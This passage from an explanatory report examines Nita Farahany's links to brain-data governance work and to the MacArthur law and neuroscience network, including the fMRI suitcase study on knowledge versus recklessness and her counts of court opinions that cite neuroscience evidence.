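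Farahany was also working on the subject outside the group. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), dated six days before the meeting, covers many of the same issues. All five authors, including Farahany, were at Duke. The group did not write the paper, although its lead author, Margot Hanley, spoke to the group about privacy and Farahany told members about the paper. The meeting summary lists it among Farahany's own updates.

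The paper also has a wider scope, since Hanley and colleagues write for companies and policymakers as well as scientists, whereas the group advises a public funder. They describe developers combining old clinical recordings with data from commercial headsets, and a start-up testing a model in intensive care at the Cleveland Clinic. A company that takes no NIH money has little reason to follow NIH's advice. Besides privacy, consent, bias and governance, the paper covers how to share the benefits with the people who supplied the data. Hanley and colleagues suggest relying less on ownership and copyright, which dominate arguments about text, and more on stewardship, dignity and collective control. They offer interim safeguards and do not claim to have resolved the issues.

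The day after the group met, Farahany summarised its discussion for the Multi-Council Working Group in a 15-minute agenda slot. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) Meeting* (2026) covers her summary in a single sentence and records no response to it. NIH scheduled the ethics group's next meeting for August 2026. The public record does not make clear whether that meeting took place or NIH has acted on any of the January proposals.

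## The MacArthur law and neuroscience network and Farahany's part in it

The MacArthur Foundation funded two programmes on brain science and law, and hoped that judges and lawyers would use their research. Farahany belonged to neither programme, but studied the same questions, spoke at the second programme's events and sat on a commission that the second programme advised.

### From a broad project to a narrower network

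The foundation announced the Law and Neuroscience Project in October 2007 with an initial $10 million grant. Michael Gazzaniga, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was its first director, and the retired Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor was honorary chair of its board. Several dozen scientists, philosophers, judges and law professors took part.

The network's researchers asked whether brain science could improve judgments about a defendant's responsibility, expose lies and unreliable memories, or predict who would reoffend. They also studied how jurors and judges decide on guilt and punishment, and which kinds of brain evidence criminal courts should admit.

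According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *History*, the project carried out 35 empirical studies and produced 69 other papers, four edited books and four databases. It ran seven conferences and found speakers for 13 more, which together reached over 800 judges. That figure measures attendance, not any effect on the judges' rulings.

The project's most lasting product may be a chapter in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which federal judges use. Hank Greely and the Stanford psychologist Anthony Wagner, both members of the project, wrote the manual's first guide to neuroscience in 2011. The National Academies' fourth edition (2025) also has a neuroscience guide, which explains that machine learning has made EEG much more valuable, but that scientists are still very far from deeply understanding how the brain works.

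In 2011 the foundation gave Vanderbilt University $4.85 million for a second phase, the Research Network. Owen Jones, a Vanderbilt professor of law and biology who had led the end of the first phase, became its director. Vanderbilt Law School's *Landmark law and neuroscience network expands at Vanderbilt* describes a plan to follow up the first phase's best leads on three problems in criminal justice:

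- **Mental states:** what was a defendant or witness probably thinking at a particular time?
- **Capacity:** how well could a defendant control their own behaviour?
- **Evidence:** should a court admit a given kind of brain evidence, and how should it evaluate it in an individual case?

The foundation's support for the network eventually reached $7.6 million, according to *Millions have been invested in the emerging field of neurolaw* (2020), a feature in the American Bar Association's *ABA Journal*.

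On capacity, the psychologist BJ Casey found that in emotional situations, people aged 18 to 21 are closer to teenagers than to older adults in both behavior and brain activity. Casey still thinks courts should hold young adults accountable, but perhaps in a different way.

Wagner's group studied brain scans as evidence of what a person remembers. In one study, students wore cameras around their necks for three weeks, then looked at photos in a scanner. More than 90 percent of the time, an algorithm could tell whether a photo came from the student's own camera or someone else's, but it did little better than chance on some other distinctions. In another study, people learned to hide the signs of a memory. False memories also produced almost the same brain patterns as true ones, so the scans would do little to help a court identify an honest but mistaken witness, which may be where it needs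 help most.

The problem that Farahany raised with BioEdge applies to all of this work. A difference between groups may explain little about one defendant. For example, people with a certain brain injury may often lose control of their impulses, but many never commit a crime.

### The suitcase experiment

Criminal law often makes the punishment depend on what the defendant knew. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states follow, a courier who is certain that a suitcase contains drugs carries them *knowingly*. A courier who isn't sure, but is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it does, carries them *recklessly*, which is less serious. In a killing, the difference can determine whether the defendant is eligible for the death penalty. But in an earlier study by members of the network's first phase, people who read descriptions of crimes confused the two mental states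 about 45 percent of the time.

In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) tested whether knowledge and recklessness look different in an fMRI scanner. They scanned 40 people as they decided whether to carry a hypothetical suitcase through a checkpoint. On each trial, participants saw between one and five suitcases, only one of which held valuable contents such as documents or microchips. If they agreed to carry one, it was chosen at random.

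Participants knew what they would be carrying when the screen showed one suitcase, but when it showed five, they knew only that there was a one in five chance. They also saw ten tunnels, some with guards, which showed the risk of a search, from zero to 80 percent. They could gain money by getting the contents through, but faced a fine if a guard caught them.

Half of the participants saw the search risk before the suitcases, and the other half saw it afterwards. The researchers trained a statistical model on brain activity from the moment the suitcases appeared, using only trials on which the participant agreed to carry one. They then used the model to predict, on data they had left out of training, whether the participant had seen one suitcase (knowing) or a particular larger number (reckless). The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

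| Choice the model had to make | Search risk shown first | Suitcases shown first |
|---|---|---|
| One suitcase or two | 55.3% | 32.2% |
| One suitcase or three | 79.6% | 35.3% |
| One suitcase or four | 75.7% | 34.2% |
| One suitcase or five | 71% | 32.1% |

When participants already knew the search risk, the model clearly beat chance (50%) except in distinguishing one suitcase from two, where recklessness is closest to knowledge. Lawyers would probably most want to settle those close cases.

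When participants saw the suitcases first, the model did worse than chance. Vilares and colleagues suggest that these participants may have waited to see the search risk before working out their position. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The successful half of the experiment also had only 20 participants.

The visual difference between one suitcase and five can't alone explain the model's success, because both groups saw the same pictures and the model failed in one group. Activity in visual areas did help it identify reckless trials, though.

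Lawyers could not yet use even a far more accurate model to show a jury what a defendant was thinking during a crime. The researchers recorded brain activity at the moment of the decision, but a defendant would normally be scanned only after the crime. Nobody knows whether a scan can reveal a state of mind from minutes earlier, let alone years. Vilares and colleagues suggest testing whether pictures of the crime scene could recreate that state of mind.

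The model also depended on the researchers knowing the correct label for each trial. They could label a trial "knowing" because they had put a single suitcase on the screen. In a real case, what the defendant knew is in dispute. The model could also classify a brain pattern only as knowing or reckless. The same pattern might appear when someone judges a probability that has nothing to do with crime, so it means little unless the court already has reason to think the defendant was in one of those two states.

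The participants all came from one part of Virginia, knew the exact odds and faced no risk of prison. Vilares and colleagues warn against changing legal practice based on a single study or even a few.

In a murder case described by the ABA Journal, Larry Lotz, an Illinois man who had shot his wife, argued that he was insane at the time, partly on the basis of a later PET scan that showed signs of Alzheimer's disease. A psychiatrist testified for the defence but acknowledged under cross-examination that Lotz had called 911, said how many shots he had fired and confessed in detail. The judge rejected the insanity defence and convicted Lotz of second-degree murder. His actions just after the shooting were probably better evidence of his state of mind than a scan taken later.

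The suitcase experiment is more useful for a different legal question. Some scholars suspect that knowledge and recklessness are arbitrary legal categories with no basis in psychology, which would make it unjust to punish one more harshly than the other. The experiment is modest evidence that the categories are real. Stephen Morse, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, was one of the study's ten authors, though he is also a well-known sceptic about neuroscience in court. He called it "modest but serious progress", which seems about right.

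Farahany was not. The MacArthur Foundation helped pay for the experiment, and the experiment's limits fit what Farahany had told BioEdge about the weakness of scans taken after a crime.

### Advice to a commission on which Farahany sat

When the Bioethics Commission asked for comments on neuroscience, Jones, Bonnie and colleagues (2014) replied in *Law and Neuroscience* with 16 recommendations from the network. The recommendations addressed three questions: how to help the justice system decide whether to admit neuroscientific evidence and how much weight to give it, how research could make brain technology more useful in criminal justice, and what else to do about the ethical problems. Vanderbilt Law School's *Recommendations from MacArthur Research Network on Law and Neuroscience* highlights two of them: training for judges and others in criminal justice, and clear guidelines for applying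 neuroscience to criminal cases.

Farahany received this advice as a commissioner and was not one of its 15 authors. The commission's call for better teaching materials for judges may have come from the network, but Farahany needed little persuading, having spoken about neuroscience evidence at a conference of federal judges in August 2011, alongside Jones, Greely and Morse.

Farahany was also linked to the network through the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*, which she had co-founded. The network published its advice in the journal's first volume.

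### Was Farahany a member?

The published member lists clearly suggest that Farahany was not a member of the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience. The first phase's list has 37 names, including Greely, Jones and Martha Farah, but not Farahany. For the second phase, she does not appear in Vanderbilt's launch announcement, the MacArthur Foundation's list or the network's *Network Administration* page.

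The network also had "scholars", who served on its working groups without being full members. Greely was one of them, but the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *Network Scholars & Guests* lists Farahany only among the people who attended or presented at meetings.

One of those events was a conference for practising lawyers that the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience and the American Bar Association held in Chicago on 27 April 2013. Farahany spoke on "Behavioral Science in U.S. Law" in a session on neuroscience in the courtroom. In the network's briefing materials, *The Future of Law and Neuroscience* (2013), the biographies of Morse and the law professor David Faigman mention their membership of the network, while Farahany's mentions the Bioethics Commission but not membership of the network.

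A quick search of the network's website could still wrongly suggest that Farahany was a member. Martha Farah, whose surname is easy to confuse with Farahany's, was on the second phase's first list of members and later became a senior consultant. The network also lists a chapter by Greely, Farahany and James Coleman among publications by first-phase members. Greely's membership would be enough to explain that entry, but Greely may not have written the chapter. Duke's record of the chapter, *Genetics, Neuroscience, and Criminal Responsibility* (2009), lists only Coleman and Farahany, as do the Chicago briefing materials. Greely wrote the preceding chapter in the same book, which Farahany edited, so somebody probably merged the two entries.

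### Farahany's counts of court opinions

Farahany's best-known research on this subject is a count of written opinions in which American judges discussed a criminal defendant's use of neuroscience or behavioural genetics. A conference abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2012) gives a count of over 700 opinions from 2005 to 2009, all from the legal database Westlaw.

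By late 2013, Farahany and a team of 20 law students and undergraduates had found more than 1,500 opinions from 2005 to 2012, according to Scientific American's *My Brain Made Me Pull the Trigger*. Farahany published the analysis for those years in *Neuroscience and Behavioral Genetics in US Criminal Law* (2016). A later review by Farahany and Greely found more than 2,800 opinions from 2005 to 2015, the ABA Journal reports.

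The annual number rose from about 100 in 2005 to as many as 300 in 2012, according to *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing*, which probably takes these figures from Farahany's study. Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019), in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, cite a review that found similar rates of increase outside the United States, in Canada, the Netherlands, and England and Wales, with a levelling off around 2010.

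Most defendants used the evidence to seek a lighter punishment, for example by arguing that they were more impulsive than other people. About 40 percent of the cases were for capital murder, according to Pacific Standard's *How Courts Use Neuroscience*. Other defendants argued that they were not fit to stand trial, or that their lawyers had represented them badly. Some courts agreed that a lawyer had failed a client by not presenting neuroscience evidence.

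Farahany has told judges that brain evidence rarely wins an insanity defence but works better on questions of fitness for trial. *Brain Science Can Balance the Scales of Justice, Scholars Tell Judges* reports one of Farahany's examples, a 68-year-old doctor accused of Medicaid fraud. The defence showed that the doctor had a form of dementia that destroys insight and judgment, and the doctor went to a nursing home instead of prison. Prosecutors use neuroscience too, sometimes to argue that a defendant is dangerous.

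*The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing* estimates that only about 20 percent of defendants who used such evidence got a favourable result. This figure doesn't measure the evidence's effect, because some of those defendants may have won for other reasons. A fair test would compare defendants who used brain evidence with similar defendants who had none.

Written opinions are also a poor sample of criminal cases. In Duke Science & Society's *Neuroscience Is Getting Its Day in Court, Whether It’s Ready or Not*, Farahany says that neuroscience is "more prevalent than my numbers show", because most cases that involve it produce no written opinion. Her totals are therefore better read as a minimum.

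The missing cases probably differ from the ones Farahany found. The opinions in the 2005–2012 count came from appeals, and American prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal, so a case in which a jury acquitted because of a brain scan would almost certainly be absent. Death sentences nearly always lead to an appeal, which inflates the share of capital cases. Complaints about defence lawyers also usually come after a conviction. The rise over time could partly reflect judges mentioning brain evidence more often, as well as defendants using it more.

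There is little basis for crediting Farahany's count to MacArthur money. The network's first phase did build databases and study trends in the use of neuroscientific evidence, but neither the foundation nor the network lists the count among its products, and the network's list of members' publications omits the 2016 study. The clearest connection is a review by Aono, Yaffe and Kober that summarises Farahany's results, since Gideon Yaffe was a member of the network.
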